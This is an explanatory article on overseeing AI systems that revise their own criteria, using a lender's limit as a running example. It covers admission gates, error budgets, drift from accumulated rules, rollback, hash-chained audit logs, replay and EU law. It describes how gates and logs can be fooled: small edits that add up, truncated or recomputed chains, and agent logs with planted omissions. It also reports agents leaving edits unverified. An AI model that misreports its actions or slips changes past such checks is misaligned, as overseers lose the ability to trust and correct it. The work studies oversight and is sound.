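Akhtyamov tested the design on a simulation of compliance screening, in which a bank checks whether a company's owners match names of concern. A match might be with an official designation, a news report of wrongdoing or a politician. For each alert, the system flags or clears the case. At first it has to flag a case if the type of match counts and the person owns at least 25% of the first company in the ownership chain.

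Each run contains 23,000 alerts. After 70% of them, the supervisor reinterprets the rule in one of three ways:

- The threshold rises to 30%, 40% or 50%.
- Some types of match no longer count on their own.
- The 25% threshold applies to the effective stake, which is the product of the stakes along the chain. Stakes of 50% and 40% make an effective stake of 20%, which is below the threshold although each link is above it.

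Each reinterpretation makes the old system flag too many cases. Akhtyamov simulated all three at three levels of severity, with ten random repetitions of each combination, for 90 runs in total.

Analysts review every flagged case but only 5% of cleared ones, so their reviews catch nearly all the false alarms and hardly any of the cases the system should have flagged. The system first tests small edits to the threshold or the list of match types. If these fail for three cycles in a row, it tests replacing the whole check with another from a library.

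The gate applies two conditions. The first is that the edit reduces the kind of error that prompted it. Let n be the number of past cases in which that error was possible, b the number in which the edit removes the error, and c the number in which the edit introduces it. The improvement g and its variance v are

g = (b − c) / n

v = (b + c) / n² − (b − c)² / n³

and the gate requires

g − 1.96 × √v > 0

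so that the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance. The second condition looks at every past case that the current version gets right. The edit may turn at most 0.5% of those answers wrong.

One of the rejected edits shows why the gate needs both conditions. The system was raising too many false alarms about officially designated people, so it proposed to stop counting designations. Among 4,561 past cases that it should have cleared, the edit removed 287 false alarms and introduced 4. This improvement of 6.2 percentage points, with a lower bound of 5.5, met the first condition. But the edit also turned 864 of 6,696 correct answers (12.9%) wrong, because it let through designated owners with large stakes, so the gate rejected it. After 20 more small edits and four replacement checks had failed, the system proposed the correct check on effective stakes. This reduced false alarms by 26.3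 percentage points and turned only 21 correct answers (0.31%) wrong, and the gate admitted it.

### What happened with and without the gate

Akhtyamov compared ten arms, or variants of the set-up, on the same cases. Four were reference points: no reinterpretation, a reinterpretation with no response, the correct update applied at once, and the correct update from an engineer 2,000 cases later. Three used only small edits or only replacements. The other three used both kinds of edit and differed in how they admitted changes:

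| | Full gate | Gate with outdated labels | No gate, only a check on visible errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edits proposed | 7,449 | 8,490 | 5,353 |
| Edits admitted | 144 | 0 | 550 |
| Admitted edits that increased errors on held-out history | 0 | 0 | 309 |
| Rejections of the exactly correct version | 25 | 470 | 0 |
| Runs that ended with more than 10% of flags missed | 0 | 0 | 49 |

In the arm without a gate, the system kept any edit that reduced the errors visible in the latest 500 cases. False alarms, which the bank could easily see, fell to about 2%, the same as with the correct update, but often because the system flagged fewer cases. In the medium-severity runs where news reports of every type no longer counted on their own, it ended up missing an average of 79.7% of the cases it should have flagged. It also made more errors along the way than a system that did not adapt. The missing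 gate did little harm when the threshold rose, because flagging less happened to be the right response.

A lender has the opposite problem, because it sees which borrowers default but not which refused applicants would have repaid. A gate could keep the system from tightening the limit for that reason only if its past cases included people between 36% and 40% whose repayment the lender had observed, either because they borrowed before the limit was cut or because they were approved at random. Screening is easier in this respect because the correct answer follows from the facts on file.

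The outdated labels caused the opposite problem. In this arm, the gate judged edits by the answers that had been correct before the reinterpretation, so every good repair looked like damage. The gate rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct version 470 times. The full system avoided this because Akhtyamov relabelled the past cases with the new rule. In a real bank, compliance staff would have to write that rule as code. Akhtyamov concludes that people still supervise the rule, while the system works out by itself how to follow it.

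If the staff code the rule wrongly, the gate will favour edits that reproduce their mistake. Robodebt would have had this problem if officials had labelled past cases by income averaging. A gate would then have counted accurate debts as errors and blocked the edit that fixed the calculation.

The 0.5% tolerance was also too strict in the hardest setting, where the effective stake mattered in 70% of cases. The gate rejected the correct repair 24 times there because of random noise, and five of the ten runs never recovered. The simulation flips the same 2% of answers before and after an edit, so the old check is sometimes right by accident. The correct check gets those cases wrong, and the gate counts them as damage. A repair that changes many answers creates many of these apparent errors. With a 1% tolerance, all ten runs recovered. Neither tolerance let a harmful edit through, so the experiment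 does not show what harm a looser tolerance might allow.

### How far the simulation can be trusted

The experiment used only synthetic data and no language model. A fixed program applied the criterion, and a random search through a list of possible edits generated the proposals. The search could always reach the correct repair. The experiment therefore tests how well the gate sorts proposals, but not whether a language model would come up with good ones. A language model would also write free text, which can change behaviour in more ways than a new threshold can.

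Akhtyamov calls the check on held-out history weak. The gate used every second past case, and the check used the others. Both halves came from the same stream and got their labels from the same rule, so an edit that passed on one half would almost always pass on the other. The last 3,450 alerts of each run, all from after the reinterpretation, are better evidence. On those alerts, the gated system missed about 2% of the flags at every severity, no more than the correct update did.

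The comparison with human engineers assumes that an engineer takes 2,000 cases to respond, but nobody measured how long engineers take. Under that assumption, the gated system made fewer extra errors than the engineer at medium severity, but the engineer did better in the hardest setting.

The simulated cases also had no protected characteristics such as ethnicity, so a repair could have shifted errors onto one group without the gate detecting it. Each run had only one reinterpretation and at most four admitted edits, too few to show what happens when edits accumulate.

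### A fixed budget for wrong approvals

A gate that tests thousands of edits will approve some bad ones by chance. Under Akhtyamov's first condition, a worthless edit has about a 2.5% chance of appearing to help, so about 25 of every 1,000 worthless edits could meet that condition. These chance results mattered little in the simulation, where the random flips stayed the same between versions, but they would matter with a language model that answers differently each time.

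Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, deals with this by giving the gate a total error budget for the whole life of the system. In a simple version, a 5% budget could allot 2.5% to the first approval, 1.25% to the second, and half the previous amount to each one after that. The chance of even one mistaken approval would then stay below 5%, however many edits the gate approved. Sengupta's allotments shrink more slowly, and the tests are sequential, like those in the previous section. In each round, the system issues a certificate that records the decision (accept, hold, reject or "no solution found"), the share of the budget used and the measurements behind the decision. An auditor can add up the shares to check whether the system exceeded its budget.

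The more often a system has changed, the less of the budget remains and the stronger the evidence it needs for another edit. That seems a reasonable default for a lender, though it could delay an urgent repair.

Sengupta tested the approach on 52 software bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. The number of bugs fixed rose from 24 to 28 with one strong language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These figures come from single runs, so differences of four or five bugs could be due to chance. Sengupta also left the gate for harness edits out of these runs because it took too long, so the gains provide little evidence about whether that gate works. The underlying mathematical guarantees assume that the data come from outside the system, and Sengupta leaves open whether the guarantees hold when an agent's own actions produce the data.

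### Rules that agents write for themselves

In *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification*, Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2026) limit self-revision in agents that run on real language models. When an agent stops making progress on its tasks, it writes itself a new rule, and a separate program that the agent cannot edit decides whether to keep it. The program replays up to three earlier sessions in which the agent failed in a similar way and up to two protected sessions, in which it did well on some measure. All measures run from 0 to 1. The new rule must raise the relevant measure by at least 0.05 in one of the failed sessions and must not lower any measure by 0.05 or more in any session.

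The gate decided about 800 proposals by replay, admitting 420 and rejecting 383. Of the rejected rules, 211 had fixed the failure that prompted them but made something else worse. So about a third of the rules that fixed their target failure appeared to do damage elsewhere, and a gate that tested only for improvement would have admitted them all. The true share could be higher, because two protected sessions cover very little of what an agent does. It could also be lower, because agents vary between attempts and a measure can fall by 0.05 in a replay without any new rule. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often repeating a replay would give the same result.

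When the program could not replay old sessions for a task, it monitored the next three sessions instead. It kept the rule if the failure became less common, without checking whether the rule made anything else worse. This weaker check rejected no rules on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks where replay was never possible.

A trial also works only if the new rule is in force. A lender testing a new limit would therefore refuse real applicants under a limit that had not yet passed its trial. It could instead keep using the old limit and calculate what the new one would decide, but then it would not learn whether applicants accepted only under the new limit would repay.

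In all 16 pairs of runs, agents with the gated rules had a higher average task score than agents without them, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. The experiment did not test agents that kept their rules without a gate, so it is unknown how much of the benefit came from the gate. The full arrangement cost 1.72 times as much as the plain agent and took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

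### Small changes that add up

A gate tests one change at a time, so a series of acceptable changes can add up to a result that nobody would have approved. The lender's limit could fall from 40% to 36% in eight steps of half a percentage point, each too small to cause concern.

*HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in a system where one language model edits the harness of another. The system's gate was meant to reject any edit that made the agent fail a task it had solved before. In a test with simulated customer service for a telecoms company, the gate admitted five edits in a row that each added a reminder to the agent's instructions. The agent's compliance with the company's rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as later reminders conflicted with earlier ones. After a sixth reminder, compliance fell 14 points to 80.7%. The model that reviewed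 the proposals had flagged that the previous five edits were of the same type, but it approved the sixth.

The gate did not detect the growing conflict because the agent had two attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. An agent that succeeds in 90% of its attempts passes such a check 99% of the time. If an edit lowers its success rate to 70%, the agent still passes 91% of the time. Several edits can weaken the agent before it visibly fails a task.

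The system recovered two rounds later, when it replaced the reminders with a different kind of edit. Another agent, under the same kind of gate, had not recovered after fifteen rounds of editing. It answered 49.5% of a set of 103 research questions correctly, down from 73.8% after four rounds.

Tayebati and colleagues found a milder decline. In one of their configurations, the agent with gated rules began slightly ahead of the plain agent on the task score, by 0.017, and ended slightly behind, by 0.016. Meanwhile, its active rules grew from 13 to 70, all of which had passed the gate. The rules may have contradicted each other, or the agent may have struggled to use so many. Five configurations, including this one, had enough data to follow over time, and three of them showed the opposite trend, so accumulating rules does not always do harm.

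### What remains after an edit is undone

Restoring an earlier version is easy when the criterion is a text file, but the system may have changed in other ways while the edit was in force. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, tested this with a language model whose instructions told it to be careful and acknowledge uncertainty. Tallam changed the instructions to favour short, decisive answers and let the model store memories of users who rewarded speed. Tallam then restored the original instructions and kept the memories. A second language model scored how strongly the answers showed the brief, decisive style. The score was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 after the change and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the change that survived was

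(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

or about two thirds.

The experiment used only five tasks. In a larger pilot with two other models, Tallam measured how far the answers moved from the original ones, without using a model as judge. The answers again stayed far from the originals after Tallam restored the instructions. But the pilot did not test restoring the instructions and clearing the memory together, and Tallam acknowledges that it cannot identify memory as the cause. Almost any extra text given to the models might have changed their answers as much.

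The lender's case supports the point without an experiment. If the lender restores the 40% limit but keeps the repayment data from the months when the limit was 36%, the system has no recent loans between 36% and 40% to learn from and may soon propose the same cut again. The woman with a ratio of 38% also stays refused unless someone reopens her application. A rollback plan therefore has to cover the system's memory and training data, as well as the people it made decisions about in the meantime.

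### Audit debt and limits on total change

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, connects the state that self-improving agents accumulate with the term "audit debt". The comparison with debt is useful because each change that passes a quick test leaves some checking for later, and the amount of checking left grows faster than the number of changes. Thirteen rules form 78 pairs that could conflict, and seventy rules form 2,415. A test that replays five sessions can exercise only a few of these pairs.

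Missing records make the debt harder to clear. Of the 24 working systems in the survey, 83% had public code, but only 38% had public random seeds or execution traces, which are needed to reproduce a run. Such records may not have been required for these research tools, but an auditor would face the same problem with a lender that kept only its current code.

One reply, which Tallam recommends, is to compare the system periodically with a fixed baseline and raise an alert when the total deviation grows too large. Akhtyamov's gate measures damage against the current version, so the reference point shifts with every edit. Twenty edits that each made 0.5% of the correct answers wrong could together spoil almost 10% of the originally correct answers, even though each edit stayed within the tolerance. If the gate also compared every proposal with version 1, the tolerance would apply to the total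 damage.

The choice of baseline can determine whether a comparison reveals a decline. In the telecoms test, compliance before the sixth edit was 94.7%, more than five points below the best earlier version but still above the original 89.5%, so a comparison with the original alone would have missed the fall. A baseline can also become outdated, as the gate with old labels did. When the law changes, a person has to set a new baseline and record why, or the comparison will penalise the system for complying.

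A second reply is to set a budget for total change, which limits how far the system may move, whereas Sengupta's budget limits the chance of a wrong approval. The lender's range of 38% to 42% is such a budget and would catch the eight small steps as easily as one large one. For a free-text criterion, the operator could keep a fixed set of test cases and require a person's approval once more than, say, 10% of the answers differ from those of version 1. Counting changed decisions is safer than counting changed words, because deleting one type of match from a list can change hundreds of answers. When a language model writes the instructions, Akhtyamov suggests also limiting their length and the number of rules.

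Such a budget would sometimes stop a good change. In Akhtyamov's worked example, the correct repair altered at least 1,200 of 8,050 past answers, or about 15%. With a 10% budget, the system would have had to ask a person first. That delay seems acceptable for a change of this size, provided somebody is available to answer.

Another remedy, from Chen and colleagues, is to keep several versions of the harness and send each task to the version that handles such tasks best, so an edit that helps with one kind of task cannot damage the others. On the 103 research questions, this raised the final score from 49.5% to 87.4%. The approach would be harder to justify in lending, where it could mean applying different limits to different kinds of applicant.

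The most thorough reply is to repeat the full audit at set intervals or whenever the change budget runs out. Tayebati and colleagues included a partial version, a program that retested the whole set of active rules on stored cases. It was not suited to catching the decline they observed, because it replayed only sessions in which something had once gone wrong and checked for a large drop in a single case, whereas the decline consisted of small losses over many tasks. A repeat audit therefore needs enough fresh cases from the system's current work to detect a small loss.

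The system should stop revising itself during that audit, or the auditor's report will describe a version no longer in use. A full audit can take months, so the lender would have to choose between long periods with a frozen limit and long periods in which only the gate had checked the changes. A narrow range of permitted limits makes the second option easier to accept, since even an undetected mistake could move the limit by only a few points.

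## Reconstructing the criterion behind a past decision

Suppose the applicant with a ratio of 38% was refused in March and complains in September, when version 12 is running. To check her refusal, an auditor has to recover version 7, confirm that it was in force when the system decided, and apply it to her details. People who want fixed criteria doubt that anyone can do this reliably after the system has revised its criterion. Whether they are right depends on the kind of system and on what the lender stored at the time.

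### What a decision record has to hold

The amount an operator has to store grows with the number of things that can affect the decision:

| System | What to keep of the criterion | What to keep for each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Rule table | Every dated version of the table, and the software that reads it | The facts of the case, the version and the output |
| Frozen model | One copy of the parameters, and the code that prepares the inputs | The inputs as the model received them, the version, the software settings and the output |
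| Model that keeps learning | A copy of the parameters after every update, or a starting copy and every update in order | The same, with the number of the latest update |
| Agent built on a hosted language model | The agent's instructions and notes at that moment, and the provider's identifier for the model | The full prompt, sampling settings, retrieved documents, tool calls and responses, and everything the model wrote |

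A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, so the operator usually cannot keep a copy. Sampling settings control how the model picks each word. They include the random seed and the temperature, which sets how random the choice is.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish actions that merely appear in a log from actions that an auditor can reconstruct. If a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the result, the auditor learns very little. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant entry, an auditor cannot determine whether the system complied, however many other entries there are. If the lender never logged the version, it could log a hundred events for each application and still be unable to establish the limit.

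*Brain API* (2026), which describes a control system for agents, compared two kinds of record on six questions an auditor might ask. A log with only a proposal and a verdict was enough to answer two of them. A fuller record, which included the alternatives and how the system ranked them, was enough to answer all six, and the researchers could reconstruct all ten decisions they tested from it alone. That is a small sample, and the test shows only that each decision followed from the recorded rankings, not that the rankings were right.

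*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes that developers also log an agent's reasoning, including the plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced it. These logs can help an investigator, but a model's written reasoning is another output and may not describe what determined the decision.

### A hash-chained log in three entries

The lender is a party to the applicant's dispute, so its records are weak evidence if it can quietly change them. A hash-chained log makes changes easier to detect. Each entry has a hash, a short fingerprint computed from that entry and the hash before it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a prototype in which a program recomputes the whole chain and reports the position of the first mismatch.

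In a toy version, the chain starts from 0. Each new entry's fingerprint is calculated by multiplying the previous fingerprint by 3, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Version 7 takes effect, with a limit of 36% | 3 × 0 + 36 = 36 | 36 |
| 2. Version 7 refuses an applicant with a ratio of 38% | 3 × 36 + 38 = 146 | 46 |
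| 3. Version 8 takes effect, with a limit of 37% | 3 × 46 + 37 = 175 | 75 |

Suppose a manager later changes the 36% in the first entry to 37%, to make the cut look smaller. The first fingerprint should now be 37, but the log still has 36. If the manager changes that to 37 too, the second fingerprint will be wrong, because it should then be 49. With this toy formula, it is easy to find another entry with the same fingerprint (a limit of 136% would also give 36), but real logs use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to do this.

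The manager can still recompute all three fingerprints as 37, 49 and 84, and the altered log will then pass the check. *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a log of this kind, acknowledges that the chain alone does not stop someone who controls the storage from doing this. The remedy is to regularly give an outsider the latest fingerprint, much as an operator publishes a commitment. An auditor who already holds the original final fingerprint, 75, will notice that it is now 84. The outsider has to be independent of the dispute. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) gives the example of Amazon's CloudTrail, which checks the integrity of cloud logs but relies on Amazon to operate it honestly.

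Cutting off the end of a log is even easier than rewriting it. If the manager deletes the third entry, the first two still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026) reports this weakness in its own log, whose check accepts a shortened or even empty list. The outsider's fingerprint also reveals deletions, but only of entries made before the outsider received the fingerprint.

No chain can detect an entry that was false when the system wrote it. If the system applied a limit of 36% but logged 40%, the chain would preserve the 40%, just as it would preserve a mistyped salary.

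### Missing entries and the need for a second record

A system can also fail to log something. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which an agent's signed and chained log passes every check and lists three emails, but the mail gateway, which other staff run, shows that four left the agent's account.

Zhao proves that the agent's log alone could not establish whether the agent had always complied with its rules. In Zhao's example, two histories have identical logs. In one, the agent did only what the log lists, while in the other it also broke a rule and did not log it. An auditor who sees only the log cannot tell which history occurred, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". One well-documented violation can disprove a claim that the agent always complied, but confirming the claim requires evidence that no action went unrecorded. Zhao constructed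 the example for teaching and has not tested the method on real audits.

Experiments suggest that the problem is common. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen agent frameworks and found that in all of them, only the harness, the software that runs the agent, wrote the record. Readers of such records could name what had gone wrong in up to nine runs in ten, but even the best reader noticed only half of the alterations the researchers had made. Zhao reports that when the researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications, a hash chain over the harness's log flagged none, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

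The lender could use a credit bureau's list of enquiries as a second record of who applied, but the list would not show which limit the system used. To establish that, someone outside the lender would have to receive each version as it took effect and recompute a sample of the decisions.

### Auditable changes and reproducible behaviour

Even a complete and accurate log may not let an auditor reproduce an agent's decision. Akhtyamov, whose admission gate records every proposed edit, distinguishes auditing a change from reproducing behaviour. The log shows which instructions were in force at any time, and all 540 logs from the simulation, with 43,814 records, passed verification. But an agent with the same instructions can decide differently if the provider changes the model, or if the sampling settings, the data a tool returns or the documents the agent searches have changed.

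The simulation involved no language model, so it does not measure how often recorded instructions would fail to reproduce a real agent's decision. Akhtyamov's design also does not prevent changes by the provider. For hosted models, Akhtyamov recommends pinned model versions, recorded tool responses and canary probes, which are fixed test prompts that the operator sends regularly to see whether the answers change.

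*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes the use of such a probe on 189 hosted endpoints (addresses at which customers reach a particular model) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model gave to its possible first words. These probabilities vary slightly between requests, so the researchers compared averages over 24 requests and counted only large shifts. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. If changes came at random at that rate, there would be about a 35% chance that the model had changed by the time an applicant complained six months after her refusal.

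The 19 OpenAI endpoints showed no changes, while 34 of the 37 changes involved models whose parameters anyone can download, which customers might have expected to be stable. Nobody confirmed any of the changes; two of the providers the researchers contacted would not give details, and two did not reply. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new hardware or software running the same model, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on a large marketplace returned the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary output.

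Monitoring an endpoint this way costs about 14 cents a year at the prices Chauvin and colleagues used, but it has to start before the decision being audited. It can show an auditor that today's model may not be the one used in March, but it can't recover the old model.

A model's output can vary even when nobody changes anything. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) cites a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters, run at a temperature of 0, gave 80 different answers to 1,000 identical requests. The answers varied because of how the server grouped requests into batches.

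Other results are more favourable. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which more than 98% of tokens matched when researchers regenerated an output with fixed sampling settings, and another system that reproduced outputs exactly on fixed hardware. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) found that a model running locally, with a fixed seed and one request at a time, also reproduced its outputs exactly. An agency that runs its own model can therefore make its decisions repeatable by controlling these conditions. For a customer of a hosted service, a 98% match offers limited assurance, because "accept" and "refuse" may differ by a single token.

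### Replaying a run from its log

An operator that cannot rerun an old model can instead keep a record of its outputs. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) builds a whole agent system on this idea using event sourcing, a technique in which the log is the primary record and the system computes its current state by processing the logged events in order. The same log holds instructions, changes to instructions, tool calls and results.

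The system stores each model response under a hash of the complete request. During a replay, it looks up the stored response instead of calling the model. In strict mode, it also compares each new event with the recorded one and stops at the first difference, which reveals unpredictable behavior in the surrounding program. For instance, a step that read the current time directly would produce a different event.

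Nakajima demonstrates this with an agent that researches three companies for an investor. The run produced 671 events, with 103 model calls and 48 tool calls, and two runs gave identical logs. Both used model and tool responses recorded in advance, so the result confirms that the lookup and the surrounding program work, but not that a live agent would repeat itself. Nakajima did not measure whether the system performs tasks better than other systems, but suggests, as untested future work, that the design would suit agents that revise themselves, because an auditor could see and undo each revision.

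"Replay" can therefore mean different things. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) notes that rerunning an agent with a stored tool response tests something different from rerunning it with live data. If the lender's agent looked up the applicant's credit file in September, it would see six months of payments made since March. The paper adds that an agent may reach the same decision through different lookups, so a matching outcome does not prove that it used the same information.

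Replay also has trouble with "what if" questions, such as whether the agent would have accepted the applicant under its original instructions. Nakajima's system can branch a run at the point where the instructions changed, but restoring the original instructions creates requests that have no stored responses, so the system has to call whatever model the provider now offers. With a rule table or a stored copy of a frozen model, the auditor could calculate the answer.

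### Recorded edits that nobody checked

A log can show that an agent changed something without showing that anyone checked the change. Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, looked for such gaps in 45 sessions between April and October 2026 in which a developer worked with a coding agent. They divided the sessions into episodes, each running from one human prompt to the next, and 893 episodes included code edits. They counted an episode as unverified if the agent ran no test, build or other check after its last edit.

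Their program labelled 25.1% of the episodes unverified. One of the researchers then inspected samples by hand and found that 83.3% of the "unverified" labels were right and that 3.3% of the "verified" ones were wrong. The corrected share is

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 = 0.234

or about one in four, with a 95% interval from 17.1% to 35.7%. The sessions all came from the workstation of one of the researchers, so the rate may be very different elsewhere. The developer may also have tested some of the code outside the agent, which the log would not show. In the other direction, the program counted a check even if the check failed.

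The agents were writing ordinary code, not revising their own criteria. The finding is still relevant to self-revision, because an auditor with a perfect history of edits would not know from it whether anybody had tested version 7. An admission gate helps by logging the test result along with the edit.

Khan and Kumar also found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits (1.1%) never succeeded. A log that recorded edits when the agent requested them would wrongly show these edits as made. Akhtyamov's gate is open to the same error because it writes its entry before an edit takes effect. The lender should therefore log separately when each version starts, and label every decision with the version that made it.

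The prototype in *Soei* keeps a hash-chained log of session events and detected an entry that the researchers had altered. Its "replay" repeats the analysis of that log, not the agent's work. The rest of *Soei*, including rules for setting an agent's independence based on its record, is a proposal.

### The refusal under version 7

If the lender kept good records, an auditor can resolve the applicant's case in a few minutes. Suppose the log shows that version 7 took effect on 3 March, lowering the limit from 40% to 36%, and that version 8 replaced it on 9 March. Her decision record is dated 5 March and marked version 7. It lists monthly debt payments of $1,520 and an income of $4,000.

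The auditor checks the chain against a fingerprint that an outsider has held since March and compares the two amounts with her payslip and loan statements. Dividing 1,520 by 4,000 gives 38%, which is above 36%, so the system applied version 7 correctly.

The lender owes her a more specific reason than "your debts were too high". It should tell her that her ratio was 38%, that the limit on 5 March was 36%, and that its system had lowered the limit from 40% two days earlier because of recent repayment data. She needs the ratio to spot a mistake about her income, and the limit to know how much debt to pay off. She needs the date and cause of the change to argue that the change itself was wrong.

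Whether the refusal should stand depends on the revision rule. If the rule allowed only limits from 38% to 42%, as suggested earlier, version 7 was invalid. She would have met any limit in that range, so the lender should reverse the refusal. If the rule allowed 36%, the refusal was valid, and she can only argue that the cut was unreasonable or unlawful.

An auditor could sometimes work out a lost criterion from the decisions it produced. If the lender had lost version 7 but kept the decisions made under it, the auditor could look at other applicants from that week. If the system accepted someone at 35.9% and refused someone at 36.2% on this ground, the limit was somewhere in between. This works because the criterion is one number. It would fail for a learned model that weighs thirty facts about each person, so the auditor would need a stored copy of that model.

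### Which version should govern a review

Even with every version available, the lender has to choose which one to use when it reviews her case. Version 7, which was in force at the time and had the 36% limit, is the natural choice for finding out whether the lender made a mistake. Using it treats her like everyone else who applied that week and stops the lender from choosing a convenient standard afterwards. But the review would repeat any fault in version 7 itself, such as an overreaction to one bad month.

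The present version, with a limit of 41%, reflects what the lender has learned since and would also give her the loan. But her result would then depend on when she complained. Under version 8, with its 37% limit, she would have lost, and a lender that expected to tighten its limit could gain by delaying reviews. It would be worse if the limit had fallen since March, because someone the lender had refused by mistake could then lose the review under a rule that did not exist when she applied.

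The original version, with its 40% limit, is the only one that people at the lender chose. Returning to it makes sense if the system had no authority to make the change. But always returning to it would cancel every legitimate revision, including those that corrected errors, and after a few years the original limit might be badly out of date.

It is probably best to use the version of the criterion in force at the time to decide whether the lender made an error, or the last valid version if the change was illegitimate. The lender should assess any new application under the present version, using her current income and debts. If the cut was a mistake, the lender should also reopen the other refusals it caused.

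### Identical applicants in different weeks

Suppose another applicant with identical finances applied on 2 March, the day before the cut, and the system accepted him. The log shows that both decisions were correct under the versions in force, but not whether it was fair to treat the two applicants differently.

Fixed criteria cause the same problem whenever a person changes them, and few people think a bank must keep one limit forever. A lender whose borrowers have started to default has a reason to be stricter with the next applicant. Treating applicants differently is harder to defend if the system changed its criteria in response to noise. An applicant's result then depends partly on the luck of when they applied, and more frequent revisions create more opportunities for this to happen.

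A good archive at least lets an auditor measure how many results could have depended on timing. If the year's limits ranged from 36% to 41%, anyone with a ratio of 36% or less would have passed this test every week, and anyone above 41% would have failed it every week. If 5,000 of 100,000 applicants fell in between, timing could have changed the result for 5% of all applicants. For a learned model, the auditor could run each application through every stored version and count the people whose result changes.

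Someone still has to decide whether 5% is acceptable. The lender could reduce the share by keeping each version for at least a month, or by honouring the most generous limit of the past thirty days. Either change would slow its response to real losses.

### The cost of keeping everything

Storage is not a serious obstacle for most lenders. A credit model with a million parameters takes up about 4 megabytes, so saving a copy after each of 100,000 decisions would take 400 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. A language model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes. Saving a copy daily for a year would take about 5 terabytes, but saving one after each of 100,000 decisions would take 1,400 terabytes. An operator of such a model would have to update it less often or store only the changes.

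Logging takes little time or storage by comparison. Nian and colleagues found that checking an agent's action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Khan and Kumar fitted more than five months of one developer's sessions into a 15-megabyte log, a fifth the size of the raw transcripts.

They managed this partly by leaving out the content of messages, commands and files to protect privacy. The raw transcripts had strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, across 16 of the 45 sessions, while the smaller log had none. But nobody could replay the agent's work from the smaller log, because it omits the model's answers. The full record of a loan decision would similarly include private data such as payslips and bank statements. If the model keeps learning, the record might also include other borrowers' repayment histories.

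One compromise is to store hashes of documents instead of the documents themselves. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a safety-analysis tool that by default stores only hashes of the prompts and responses, along with the model's name, temperature and seed. A hash can prove that an applicant's copy of a document is the one the system used, but it cannot restore the document if nobody has a copy. Hashing a salary on its own gives little privacy, since someone could hash every plausible salary until one matched, so the operator should add a secret random value before computing the hash.

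For loans and benefits, it seems better to keep the full content in a separate, restricted store for as long as people can appeal, and to put only hashes in the log. The operator can then delete documents such as payslips without breaking the log's hash chain. An agent that suggests replacements for out-of-stock groceries hardly needs such an archive, because few customers will ask why it chose a particular substitute.

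## How law and supervisors treat systems that change

The law partly determines how long the lender must keep its archive and how far its system may move the limit without anyone's approval. EU law on AI and US law on medical devices come close to the fourth position, because they let a system change within limits that its maker described and assessed beforehand. US bank supervisors mostly give advice, and Colorado focuses on individual decisions. Several of these rules did not yet apply in December 2026.

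### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Before such a system goes into use, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. For credit systems, the provider does this check itself, so the check lacks the independence of an audit.

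Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification. Under the same paragraph, a change to a system that continues to learn is not a substantial modification if the provider determined the change at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

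The European Commission's *Recital 128* (a recital is an explanatory passage at the start of an EU law) describes such learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". It is slightly stricter than the article. It calls for a new assessment whenever a change, such as a change of operating system, "may affect" compliance, while the article refers to changes that do affect it. Recitals guide how a law is read but do not override it. A cautious provider would still reassess a doubtful change without waiting for evidence of harm.

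The definition does not depend on who made the change. An engineer's unplanned edit can require a new assessment, while a planned change that the system makes to itself does not.

### Which changes to the lender's limit could be predetermined

The Act might not cover the lender's original rule. It defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as decisions, and another recital excludes systems that only follow rules written by people. A fixed 40% limit is such a rule, and so was Robodebt's averaging formula. The lender's system probably falls under the Act only because it works out new limits from repayment data.

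Suppose the provider's documentation describes the revision rule suggested earlier, with limits from 38% to 42% and steps of one percentage point. The Act would probably treat different changes as follows:

| Change | Could the provider predetermine it? | New conformity assessment? |
|---|---|---|
| A step from 40% to 39% | Yes, and it did | No |
| A cut to 36% | Yes, but it did not | Only if the cut affects compliance |
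| Any limit that recent repayment data support | Only if it also sets and assesses bounds | Hard to say without bounds |
| A different limit for each postcode | Yes, if it assesses the effect on different groups | Probably, if it did not plan this |
| Use of the same score to price life insurance | No, because this is a new purpose | Yes |

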